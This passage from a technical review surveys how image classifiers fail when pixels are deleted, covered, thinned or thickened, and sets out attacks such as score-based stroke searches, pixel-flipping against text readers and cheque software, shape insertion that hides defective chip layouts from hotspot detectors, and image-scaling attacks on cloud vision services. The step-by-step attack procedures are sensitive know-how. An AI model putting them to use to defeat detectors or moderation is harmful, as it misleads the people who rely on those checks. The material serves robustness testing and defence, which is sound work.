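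Globerson and Roweis also considered deleting the same pixels from every image, as a camera with dead pixels would. This does less harm than choosing pixels separately for each image, but it is harder to plan for. They could solve it only by trying every possible set of K pixels, which is rarely feasible when K is around ten.

### Attacks on classifiers that spread their weight

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) ran the harder test in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*. Their simulated attacker picked the features in each image that would be most harmful to corrupt, and either set them to zero or replaced them with random noise of the same mean and variance.

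They defended against this by capping the size of every weight. The usual penalty on squared weights lets a classifier put a large weight on one feature and small weights on the rest, which is risky if that feature disappears. To demonstrate the risk with artificial data, they flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so that 20 ordinary features could predict them only imperfectly, and then added two features that were exact copies of the label. When one copy was deleted, neither an SVM nor their classifier made any errors. When both copies were deleted, the SVM's error rate rose to 47.7%, little better than guessing, while theirs rose to 22%, close to the best possible.

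On all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, their methods made fewer errors than both an SVM and an updated version of FDROP. That result depends on how they limited the attacker. They scored each pixel by how informative it was on its own and capped the total score of the pixels the attacker could delete, so the attacker could delete fewer pixels if they were important ones. When every pixel had the same score, the attacker could defeat all the MNIST classifiers, including their own, even with a low cap.

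Treating some pixels as harder to remove than others makes sense for sensor failures, because an engineer can install more reliable sensors where they matter most. Someone editing an image file can change a central pixel as easily as a corner one, so testers should focus more on the result that treats all pixels as equally easy to remove. Spreading the weight across pixels helps, but it didn't protect these linear classifiers against a well-informed attacker.

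van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, planned for random deletion instead. The obvious method is to train on many copies of each image with different features blanked out. They avoided the cost of making these copies by calculating the average loss over infinitely many of them. Suppose each feature disappears with probability q, and the surviving features grow by a factor of 1/(1 − q) to keep the average score the same. With a squared loss, the average for one image is

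(w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) × (the sum of the squared contributions)

The second term penalises large contributions from single pixels, because a worst-case attacker would delete those pixels. In the six-pixel example, the squared contributions add up to 1.345, while six equal contributions of 0.2 would add up to 0.24. Planning for random deletion therefore also spreads the weight across pixels, but it gives no guarantee for the worst case.

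They trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images and deleted random pixels from the 10,000 test images. With half the pixels deleted, their method cut the error rate by 40% to 60%, depending on the loss function. The best version beat FDROP at every level of deletion, and they concluded that planning for the average case was better than planning for the worst. This is convincing for faulty sensors but has little bearing on deliberate attacks, because the test deleted pixels at random, which favoured the method designed for random deletion.

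### What "zero" means

The effect of writing a zero depends on whether the tester does so before or after normalising. With the ImageNet constants for red, a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, the two zeros differ as follows:

| Where the tester writes zero | What the network receives | What it means in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| In the image file | (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12 | No red; black if green and blue are also zero |
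| After normalising | 0 | The average red value, about 124 of 255; mid-grey if all channels are zero |

Replacing a feature's value x with a filler value f changes a linear classifier's score by w·(f − x), where w is the feature's weight. If the true label y is +1 or −1, the most harmful features to replace are those with the largest y·w·(x − f), so the ranking can change with the filler.

A red value of 128 is about 0.07 after normalising. If its weight is 0.1, setting the normalised value to zero lowers the score by 0.007, while setting the raw value to zero (black) lowers it by 0.22, about 30 times as much. If the raw value was already zero, setting it to zero changes nothing, but setting the normalised value to zero raises the score by 0.21. Two testers could therefore both report "50 zeroed pixels" after running quite different attacks.

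The effect of zeroing pixels also depends on the background. On a scanned document with black ink on white paper, writing zeros into the file adds ink, so a tester who wants to erase a pen stroke has to write 255. Erasing only the stroke's edges changes its shape by making it thinner. A test report should therefore give the filler value, its scale, and the step at which the tester applied it.

### When the filler pushes the label

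Even a neutral-looking filler can affect the label. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of them. When half of each picture was missing at random, a ResNet-50's predictions, normally spread evenly over the classes, shifted towards a few unrelated ones, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The black squares look a little like a crossword, and the network seemed to be classifying their pattern instead of the rest of the photograph. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

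Once the squares covered a quarter of the picture, most of the ResNet's new labels had little to do with the original object. Filling the squares instead with the average colour of the training images, one random colour per picture, or a random colour for every pixel gave similar results. Blurring the squares caused less bias, but blur also leaves some information behind, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a picture after blurring all of it. The bias was also weaker with very large squares. It persisted in a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against small pixel changes.

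ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole grid of pixels. It can't skip the covered areas, and each black square gives the filters new edges and corners to respond to. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into squares, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information from all the tokens. The operator can drop the tokens for missing squares. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer often kept its original label even with large parts of the picture missing, and its wrong answers were usually related to the right one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also describes masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies but a transformer classifies correctly once it discards the masked tokens.

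An attacker who controls only the image can't drop tokens, so these results overstate how well a transformer would resist an attack. Jain and colleagues also made the fairer comparison, blacking out the pixels for both networks. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than when they dropped the tokens.

Transformers can still make harmful errors when parts of an image are covered. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, covered parts of brain scans with black squares. A transformer that had correctly classified a scan as "tumour" then classified it as "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided covering the central area, where tumours were most likely to be. In screening, missing a tumour is more dangerous than a false alarm, and an accuracy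 figure that combines both errors would not show this shift.

They measure the bias by comparing how often each label appears with and without the black squares:

bias = sum over labels of p′ × ln(p′/p)

Here p is a label's share of the answers on complete images and p′ is its share on masked ones. If "tumour" and "healthy" each make up half the answers on complete scans, but 20% and 80% on masked scans, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.8 × ln(1.6), or about 0.19. A value of zero means the shares haven't changed. This measure doesn't need correct labels, so a tester can calculate it for any collection of images. But it can miss errors that cancel out, such as when equal numbers of scans switch labels in each direction.

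Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias by learning a linear correction to the class scores, without retraining the network. The correction worked better when they fitted a separate version for each fraction of the image that was covered. An operator facing an attacker would have to estimate that fraction to choose the right version.

Jain and colleagues retrained their networks on pictures with half the squares missing, which greatly reduced the ResNet's bias. Some certified defences against patches also train on masked pictures, including one for traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026).

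### Scattered specks and large covered areas

Covering the same share of a picture can reduce a classifier's accuracy by very different amounts. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested versions of CLIP on photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle. They covered from 0% to 100% of each picture with mid-grey, in steps of 5%, then divided the average accuracy across these levels by the accuracy on uncovered pictures.

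Two of the models had the same clean accuracy of 34.8%, which allows a fair comparison between a convolutional network and a transformer:

| Shape of the grey covering | Convolutional (ResNet-50x4) | Transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Specks 1 to 3 pixels wide | 38.2% | 60.0% |
| Near-vertical streaks | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Random cells of a 10 × 10 grid | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0% | 54.5% |
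| One area growing from the left edge | 72.2% | 74.8% |

Fine, scattered coverings harmed the convolutional network most, and the transformer had its largest advantage on them. A larger transformer, with a clean accuracy of 81.0%, showed the same pattern. With about 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points with the bars and 60.2 with the streaks.

One reason may be that large gaps leave some parts of the vehicle intact, while specks damage every part. Where the covered area is probably matters too. If the vehicle is in the middle, an area growing from the left edge covers mostly background at first, so it may look less harmful than a block of the same size placed over the vehicle. Each test ran only once, on a few hundred photographs, so small differences in the table mean little.

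Robustness scores also need careful reading when they are shares of clean accuracy, because a model's score can fall while its accuracy on altered images rises. Van Woerden and colleagues report that training a new final layer on vehicle photographs made one model less robust. Its clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its score under specks fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying each score by the matching clean accuracy gives an average accuracy under specks of about 30% before the extra training and 32% after it.

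The colour and direction of the covering have smaller effects. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) found that most transformers, like people, did worst when the covering had colours from the surrounding scene. Convolutional networks seemed to benefit from such colours. Most of the transformers also did best with horizontal coverings and worst with diagonal ones, perhaps because of how the covering cuts across the square patches into which they divide an image. Tests that use only upright black rectangles could miss these weaknesses.

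### Removing the most important parts first

Removing the most important parts of an image first makes the test harder. Importance can be estimated from the network's gradients or, in a transformer, from its attention scores, which show how strongly the network relies on each image patch. *CODI* (2026) presents a training method for transformers and tests it with both this approach and random removal. The method outperformed the alternatives in both tests, with a larger lead under random removal when most of the image was missing.

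In a convolutional network, this kind of test may measure the effect of the filler more than the importance of the missing parts. Jain and colleagues found that their ResNet changed its labels quickly even when they removed the least important squares first. They also ranked the squares with LIME, a common tool for explaining a classifier's decisions. Blacking out the top-ranked squares changed the ResNet's labels about as often as blacking out random ones. In the transformer, dropping the tokens for the top-ranked squares changed the labels clearly more often than dropping random ones.

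A tester should remove squares in three orders: most important first, least important first, and random. If accuracy falls equally fast in all three, the filler that replaces the squares is probably causing most of the errors.

None of these rankings guarantees the worst choice, so an attacker will do better by checking the network's actual scores. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, do this with thin opaque rectangles that look like scratches. The attack needs only the scores:

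1. Try 25 random strokes and keep the one that lowers the score of the correct class most.
2. Repeat, adding strokes until they cover about 1% or 2% of the picture.
3. Take away one stroke at a time, try 25 replacements, and keep any that do more harm.

Gupta and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs per network, allowing up to 10,000 queries for each:

| Network | Any wrong label, 1% covered | Any wrong label, 2% covered | One chosen label, 2% covered |
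|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 98.4% | 43.0% |
| VGG-16, an older convolutional network | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 95.8% | 95.2% | 70.8% |

The untargeted attacks needed an average of 176 to 1,469 queries, depending on the network and the area covered. In a separate test on ResNet-50, replacing strokes helped more when the strokes covered less of the image. It raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

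These results show that a network's accuracy under random coverings is a poor guide to its accuracy under worst-case ones. Van Woerden and colleagues' larger transformer kept most of its accuracy with 80% of the picture behind grey bars, whereas a search over a few thin strokes defeated nearly every network here. The networks and pictures differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The transformer's advantage under random specks also gave it little protection against a search, in which ViT-B/16 failed about as often as ResNet-50.

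The 1% and 2% figures are the average coverage across all 500 pictures. The attack keeps adding strokes until this average reaches the threshold, but pictures that are misclassified early get only a few strokes. Harder pictures can therefore end up with more than 1% covered, and the success rate could be lower under a strict limit for each picture.

Strokes of several colours consistently worked better than strokes of a single colour, so part of the harm comes from what the attacker adds, not only from the information the strokes delete. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction between uniform occlusion, where all covered pixels take one value, and non-uniform occlusion, where each can take its own. Testers should use one fixed filler to measure how much a classifier depends on the missing parts, but let the search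 choose the colours as well if they want to know whether an attacker can succeed.

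## Changing the width and shape of features

Deleting the pixels along the edge of a pen stroke makes the stroke thinner, and filling in the pixels beside it makes it thicker. People can read handwriting in many stroke widths, so a moderate change in width usually doesn't change the correct label. But it completely changes the values of many pixels, which exceeds the limits most robustness tests set on pixel changes.

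### Dilation and erosion

Dilation and erosion are standard image operations that change the width of a stroke. Both use a small neighbourhood around each pixel, such as a 3 by 3 square, called the structuring element. *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2010) gives the usual definitions, in which dilation replaces each pixel with the highest value in its neighbourhood and erosion replaces it with the lowest. On white digits against a black background, dilation thickens strokes and erosion thins them. The effects are reversed on a scan of black ink on white paper, so a tester has to check whether the strokes are lighter or darker than the background.

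Eroding a white stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels long by one pixel on each side leaves a line one pixel wide. Ignoring the ends, the stroke loses 40 of its 60 pixels. That is only about 5% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, but each changes from white to black, the full range. On a 0–1 scale, the perturbation has an L0 norm of 40, an L2 norm of √40 (about 6.3) and an L∞ norm of 1.

An L∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 therefore never covers this change, and a good result within that budget doesn't show whether the classifier can handle thinner strokes. Raising the budget doesn't help, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey. An L0 budget of 40 would cover the change, but it would also let the attacker change any 40 pixels, which is often enough to turn one digit into another. A test of stroke width needs its own limit, such as a range of permitted widths, and people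 to confirm that the label is still correct.

For a linear classifier, thinning a white stroke lowers the score by the sum of the weights under the lost pixels. If all 60 pixels in the example have a weight of 0.02, thinning the stroke to 20 pixels reduces its contribution from 1.2 to 0.4. Thickening adds the weights of the pixels beside the stroke, some of which may count as evidence for a different digit.

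Dilation and erosion can also destroy the character. A 3 by 3 erosion erases any stroke only two pixels wide. For this reason, *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* used ten sizes of neighbourhood for dilation but only the six smallest for erosion. Too much dilation closes gaps and fills loops, as *A Study of Augmentation Methods for Handwritten Stenography Recognition* (2023) shows with a line of shorthand.

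### Measuring the effect of stroke width

One fixed erosion does much more damage to a thin digit than to a thick one. Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Morpho-MNIST*, avoid this by measuring each digit before changing it:

1. Enlarge the image four times, to 112 by 112 pixels, and convert it to pure black and white.
2. Find the centre line of each stroke and the distance from there to the nearest edge. Twice the average distance is the stroke width.
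3. Dilate or erode the digit with a disc whose radius is proportional to that width.
4. Shrink the result to 28 by 28 pixels.

Every digit then changes by roughly the same factor. The published settings thin strokes by 70% and thicken them by 100%, so a stroke 3 pixels wide becomes about 0.9 or 6 pixels wide. A stroke narrower than one pixel comes out grey after shrinking, so the thinning test is partly a brightness test. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) extends the tool so that a tester can set a digit's width and brightness. The tester can then plot accuracy against width while holding brightness constant.

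Castro and colleagues consider most of the thinned and thickened digits very plausible, but they don't report how accurately classifiers classify them. Their accuracy figures are for two local changes made at random places along the strokes: "swelling", which magnifies a small area of a stroke, and "fractures", which are three thin breaks across it.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Loss on altered digits, in percentage points |
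|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 1.5 |
| Support vector machine | 95.7% | 4.9 |
| Fully connected network | 98.0% | 7.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.0% | 5.4 |

The two neural networks were the most accurate on ordinary digits but lost the most accuracy on altered ones. Castro and colleagues suggest that the nearest-neighbour classifier lost the least because it compares the whole image with stored examples, and only a few pixels had changed. An attacker who chose where to put the breaks would probably reduce accuracy more.

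Castro and colleagues trained a small convolutional network only on digits with strokes under 3 pixels wide, then tested it on all widths. The network's uncertainty was a poor warning of unfamiliar widths. It rose for strokes above about 5 pixels but didn't rise sharply at 3. As a detector of unfamiliar widths, it scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For accuracy under thinning and thickening themselves, there are figures from Nouri (2026), in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*. The test used 20,800 handwritten letters from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, and applied a single 3 by 3 dilation or erosion:

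| Test images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.63% | 908 |
| Thickened | 95.28% | 982 |
| Thinned | 94.84% | 1,074 |

These losses are small, but 11% of the network's training images had been thickened and another 11% thinned. A network trained without such images could do much worse, and so could this one against an attacker who thins only the parts of a letter that matter for classification. Such an attacker would probably start with I and L, since confusions between them made up 344 of the 908 errors on unaltered letters.

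Training on images with altered widths may also make recognition worse. The shorthand study compared 22 ways of altering training images and found that erosion and dilation were among the few that made recognition significantly worse. With one form of dilation, the error rate rose for words but not for individual characters. Nouri's experiment doesn't contradict this, because it had no comparison network trained without altered widths. Anyone adding thinned and thickened images to a training set should therefore measure accuracy on unaltered images before and after.

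*Handwriting Trajectory Recovery with Diffusion Models* (Nagamatsu, Toyota and Uchida, 2026) describes a program that works out the path of the pen from a 64 by 64 pixel picture of a Chinese character. Its average distance from the true path was 1.57 pixels for strokes 1 pixel wide, 1.81 for strokes 2 pixels wide and 2.12 for strokes 3 pixels wide, although it had been trained on all three widths. The error of an older method, PEN-Net, rose from 2.73 to 3.40. A third method's figures at width 2 are identical to its figures in a different test, which looks like a copying error. Thicker strokes probably increase the position error by blurring the crossings and junctions that distinguish one character from another, so they could also lead a classifier to choose the wrong label.

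### Attacks on black-and-white images

Many programs that read text first convert the picture to pure black and white. This blocks most attacks that make small changes to many pixels. If the threshold is 128, a pixel with a value of 200 has to fall by at least 73 to turn black, and any smaller change has no effect. An attacker could make larger changes, but a gradient attack alters almost every pixel, so large changes would flip many of them and cover the page in specks.

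Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, treat the problem as a search for a few pixels to flip. Their attack, SCAR, needs only the confidences the model returns. At each step it tests possible flips, keeps the one that most lowers the confidence in the correct label, and stops when the label changes or it reaches its limit on flips. The limit is a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character, or 12 pixels for the 60-pixel stroke above.

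SCAR flips only pixels that touch a pixel of the opposite colour, because a single black dot in a white area is easy to see. Each flip thins or thickens a stroke at one point, so the attacker is in effect performing erosion and dilation locally, in the places where they do the most harm. To reduce the number of queries, the search first tries the neighbours of harmful pixels and pixels that were harmful at the previous step, since these tend to be harmful too.

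Balkanski and colleagues attacked 100 MNIST digits that a convolutional network with 99% accuracy had classified correctly. A version that could flip any pixel changed the network's label for 80% of them with at most 7 flips out of 784 pixels. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries, and it eventually succeeded on nearly all the digits, as it did on lower-case letters. A rival method that flips random pixels and keeps the flips that help succeeded on about 40% of the digits before using up its budget. Balkanski and colleagues didn't ask people to read the altered digits, but most probably stayed readable, since seven flips are well below the 26 or so that Tramèr and colleagues needed to change the correct label.

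Printed text was just as vulnerable. Tesseract, a widely used open-source text reader, correctly read 100 printed four-letter English words, but flipping one pixel made it return a different English word for about half of them. This measure is strict because Balkanski and colleagues did not count misreadings that weren't in the dictionary. The effect depends on which pixel is flipped. In the word "idle", most flips made Tesseract more confident of the correct answer. The test used version 4.1.1, so the rate may differ for newer versions and other text-reading software.

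### How robust a black-and-white classifier could be

These results might suggest that a few flips will defeat any classifier of black-and-white images, but Balkanski and colleagues prove otherwise. For images with d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any

d/4 − √(2d·ln m)/2

pixel flips. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten classes, that is about 166 flips.

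The construction resembles an error-correcting code. Each class has a random black-and-white pattern, and the classifier assigns an image to the class whose pattern it matches best. Two random patterns differ in about half their pixels, and ten patterns can be chosen so that every pair differs in at least 332 of the 784. An image identical to one pattern must then change in about half of those pixels, or 166, before another pattern matches it equally well.

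That guarantee covers only the best-protected image in each class. A second theorem shows that, for an image drawn at random, some two-class linear classifier withstands √d/8 flips on average, or 3.5 flips for MNIST. This guarantee is much weaker because the contributions of randomly coloured pixels mostly cancel, leaving a small margin.

Both theorems rule out an attack that is guaranteed to fool every classifier using a small number of flips. They don't show that a useful digit reader could be this robust, because handwritten digits don't look like random patterns and some pairs of digits differ by only a few strokes.

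### Two readers that must agree

Balkanski and colleagues also tested licensed software that major US banks use to process cheques deposited by phone. The amount on a cheque appears in both figures and words. One model reads the figures, another reads the words, and the system flags the cheque if the two amounts differ. An attack therefore succeeds only if both models return the same wrong amount.

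The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%), compared with nearly all the single digits and letters. The second reader probably accounts for much of this difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the cheque software also used different models and larger images. The safeguard depends on the cheque stating the amount twice, in separate places. Two models reading the same figures would offer less protection, since attacks often transfer between models.

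### Hiding flaws in a chip layout

A detailed experiment tested one of the three threat models described earlier, in which a supplier passes off a flawed chip layout as sound. Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. The shapes are smaller than the wavelength of the light, so some arrangements, called hotspots, print badly. Physical simulation finds them accurately but slowly. A neural network that treats the layout as a picture is much faster, so a buyer might use one to check a supplier's design.

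For *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019) made 10,403 layout clips, each a black-and-white picture of an area 2 micrometres square. The clips contain vias, which are small square connections between layers of the chip, and assist features, which are thin rectangles that help nearby vias print accurately. A clip counted as a hotspot if simulation showed any via edge printing more than 2 nanometres out of place.

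Moving a via could break the circuit, so the attacker may only add assist features, up to 20 per clip. Each added feature must be a rectangle 40 nanometres wide and 40 to 90 nanometres long. It must be at least 40 nanometres from any other assist feature and outside a protected zone around each via. The altered clip would therefore pass an automatic design-rule check.

The preprocessing creates a further obstacle. It divides each picture into blocks and keeps only the broad patterns in each block, as JPEG compression does. An attacker who altered those numbers directly would get values that no legal layout could produce. But the calculation consists of weighted sums, so Liu and colleagues added it to the network as an extra first layer, which let them compute slopes for the original pixels. The white-box attack then works as follows:

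1. Compute the slope of the hotspot score for every pixel.
2. Add up the slopes inside each rectangle that the design rules allow.
3. Try the 180 most promising rectangles on the network and keep the one that lowers the hotspot score most.
4. Repeat until the network passes the clip or the attacker has added 20 rectangles.

The third step is necessary because slopes poorly predict the effect of a change as large as adding a rectangle. The black-box attack tries the allowed rectangles at every position on a grid, without using slopes.

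Liu and colleagues attacked clips that the networks had correctly identified as hotspots, 500 with the white-box method and 150 with the black-box method. They then simulated the altered clips to see whether the flaw was still there:

| | Smaller network, white-box | Smaller network, black-box | Larger network, white-box | Larger network, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips passed as sound | 99.7% | 99.7% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
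| Share of those still defective | 84.4% | 86.7% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Clips passed and still defective | 84% | 86% | 66% | 73% |
| Rectangles added, on average | 5.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Area added, on average | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Time per clip | 9 seconds | 351 seconds | 45 seconds | 677 seconds |

The row "Clips passed and still defective" is the product of the two rows above it, and is the success rate that matters to a buyer. In 13% to 23% of the apparent successes, the added rectangles had repaired the flaw, so "sound" was the correct label. Without the simulation, the headline figure of 99.7% would have overstated the danger.

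The black-box attack did at least as well as the white-box one because it tested many more candidates, though it took 15 to 40 times as long. Keeping the network's weights secret would therefore not have protected the buyer if the supplier could query the detector and see its confidence.

Even without an attack, both detectors missed 28% to 29% of the hotspots and raised false alarms on 28% of the clips without hotspots. A supplier could therefore have got more than a quarter of the flawed patterns past them unaltered. Liu and colleagues also ran a limited test on a public set of layouts, where the network was over 90% accurate. The results suggested that higher accuracy alone doesn't make a network robust, but the researchers lacked the settings to simulate those layouts and confirm that the flaws remained.

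Retraining made the attack less successful. Liu and colleagues ran the white-box attack on the training clips, used simulation to select 1,725 altered clips that were still defective, and added them to the training data with the label "hotspot". A second round added another 2,141. The attack's success rate on the smaller network fell from 99.7% to 73.6% after the first round and 37.2% after the second, while overall accuracy stayed at 73%. They attacked each retrained network afresh, so the result doesn't rely on the attacker reusing old images, but it does assume the attacker uses the same method, which can only add shapes.

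### Attacks that also remove shapes

A supplier can remove assist features as well as add them. *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that does both. The attack gives every permitted insertion or removal a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent. It then makes the changes with the largest weights, one at a time, until the label flips.

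They tested it on four groups of 400 hotspot clips. Before the attack, the detector caught 83.9% of them on average:

| Shapes changed, at most | Hotspots caught, adding and removing | Hotspots caught, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.8% | 73.4% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 56.1% |

The new attack both improved the search and removed shapes, so part of the gain may come from the better search. Yang and colleagues also don't report simulating the altered clips, so some clips counted as missed hotspots may no longer have been hotspots.

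In 2022, Pan, Chang and colleagues used this attack to compare defences in *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors*, allowing up to 20 changes per clip. They concluded that adversarial training had failed, because the attack succeeded on 44.0% of the hotspots that the retrained network had caught, compared with 40.8% for an undefended network. But they also reported that the retrained network caught 69.0% of hotspots before the attack and 59.5% after it, which implies a success rate of about 14%. The two sets of figures agree for the other networks in the comparison, so one of the numbers for adversarial training must be wrong. The paper is therefore poor evidence on whether such training helps against removal.

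The evidence for their own method is more consistent. During training, the method penalises the network if the slopes of its loss change sharply when assist features appear or disappear in places that the design rules permit. The attack's success rate fell to 18.8%, and the share of hotspots detected without an attack rose from 74.3% to 85.0%. With a similar penalty that ignored the design rules, the attack succeeded 23.1% of the time, so most of the benefit came from the general technique.

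### Coarse and fine changes in photographs

To change the shape of things in photographs, researchers need a method other than thinning strokes or adding rectangles. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) used BigGAN, a neural network that generates pictures of a requested class. Its early layers determine coarse features, such as the shape of an object, and its late layers determine fine ones, such as texture, so altering the numbers inside a chosen layer produces a coarse or a fine change. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a volcano "goldfish" after changes that darkened the sky, added lava and a rocky outcrop, and slightly altered the texture of the trees.

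The test searched for the smallest change to each picture that made a classifier return a randomly chosen wrong label. Five people voted on whether the picture still showed the original class. The table gives the average size of the change needed, so higher numbers mean a more robust classifier. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Classifier | Coarse changes only | Medium changes only | Fine changes only | All together |
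|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L2) | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (L∞) | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

Adversarial training against small pixel changes made ResNet-50 far more robust to fine changes, but coarse changes only about a third as large were enough to fool it. Dunn and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network relies mainly on texture, and that a network that has learned to ignore texture has to rely on coarser features, some of which are also unreliable indicators of the class.

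However, adversarial training was harmful only against an attacker restricted to coarse changes. An attacker who could make every kind of change at once (last column) needed a change more than eight times as large to fool the adversarially trained networks as to fool the ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on unaltered images, at 55% to 58% on ImageNet compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, which may have made them easier to fool. On MNIST, adversarial training neither improved nor worsened robustness to coarse changes.

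Tests of other large changes give mixed results. Dunn and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which adversarially trained networks did worse on images with artificial fog. The worst-case brightness and contrast tests described earlier showed a much smaller effect in the same direction. However, adversarial training gave considerable protection against Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack.

None of these later or parallel tests changes the shape of objects, so they neither confirm nor refute the main result. They do show that robustness to small pixel changes is a poor predictor of robustness to large ones. Anyone choosing between an ordinary and an adversarially trained classifier should test both on the shape changes likely to occur in the application.

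## Images that change when they are resized

An attacker can also submit a picture that looks unaltered but turns into a different one when the classifier's software shrinks it. The software shrinks almost every photograph before classifying it, and some shrinking methods read only a small share of the pixels. A resizing attack puts a second picture in those pixels, so people see the first picture and the model receives the second. Papers call this an image-scaling attack, where "scaling" refers to the picture's dimensions, not its brightness or contrast.

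### Why most pixels may not count

Shrinking a square picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side leaves one pixel for every 16. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each 4 by 4 block and ignores the other 15. Someone could therefore replace the entire shrunken picture by changing only the copied pixels, which make up about 6% of the original.

Suppose a row of eight greyscale pixels is shrunk to two. Six of them have the value 200, and the other two, one in each half of the row, are black (0). If nearest-neighbour scaling reads the two black pixels, it returns 0, 0, so a mostly light row becomes completely black. Area averaging instead takes the mean of each group of four pixels and returns (3 × 200 + 0)/4 = 150 in both places.

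Engineers call this effect aliasing. When samples are too far apart, a fine pattern can produce the same values as a coarse one, which is why a striped shirt sometimes shows false bands on television. In a resizing attack, the attacker causes aliasing on purpose by placing the altered pixels at the points the software samples.

### The two conditions of the attack

The altered picture has to look like a harmless source image before it is shrunk and like the attacker's chosen target image afterwards. The attacker could easily meet the second condition alone by pasting the target over the source, but anyone looking at the picture would notice.

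If S is the source, T the target and δ the perturbation, the attacker looks for the δ with the smallest L2 norm such that

‖shrink(S + δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Common shrinking methods compute weighted sums of pixels with fixed weights, so standard optimisation software can solve this problem without any information about the classifier.

The attack doesn't depend on the model. The small image produced by resizing can be an ordinary picture of a wolf, so a classifier that labels it a wolf is right about the image it received. Adversarial training doesn't help because the classifier isn't making an error. The attacker needs to know only the shrinking method and the size of the small image.

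In *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) described the attack and demonstrated it on Caffe, a neural network framework. People saw sheep in the pictures, but after shrinking, the classifier labelled one "white wolf" and another a kind of lynx. The default shrinking methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were all vulnerable. The paper suggested that bicubic shrinking, which combines more pixels, would be safer, but two years later a team with some of the same members successfully attacked it in all three frameworks.

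### Tests on cloud services

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also covered commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. The services didn't disclose how they shrank pictures, but the likely settings were few enough to test. The researchers considered 100 output sizes, two software libraries and three shrinking methods, for a total of 600 combinations. They tested four combinations with each probe image, so 150 queries covered them all.

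They then altered 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of them sheep, so that each would become a picture of a sheep when shrunk. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident answer for every picture. Azure returned several kinds of description, and it tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

These results show that the second condition held, but the researchers judged success by the services' answers and didn't measure whether people noticed the alterations. The services appeared to shrink the 800-by-600-pixel photographs to between 224 and 256 pixels a side, a reduction of about 2.3 to 3.6 times. In a later study, most altered pictures escaped notice only when the reduction was more than fivefold, so people might have spotted many of the alterations here. The figures also don't describe the services today. When the paper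 appeared, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed the problem and were working on fixes, and Microsoft was discussing possible solutions.

Other preprocessing can interfere with the attack. Cropping before shrinking moves the sampled points, and blurring mixes the altered pixels with their neighbours. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about such a step can often allow for it. The attack is also easier to see with some pairs of images. For example, hiding a black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots.

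Content moderation is an obvious use for the attack. Lohn (2020) notes in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* that human reviewers may see a harmless picture while the machine receives a malicious one, or people may see prohibited content that the machine marks as harmless.

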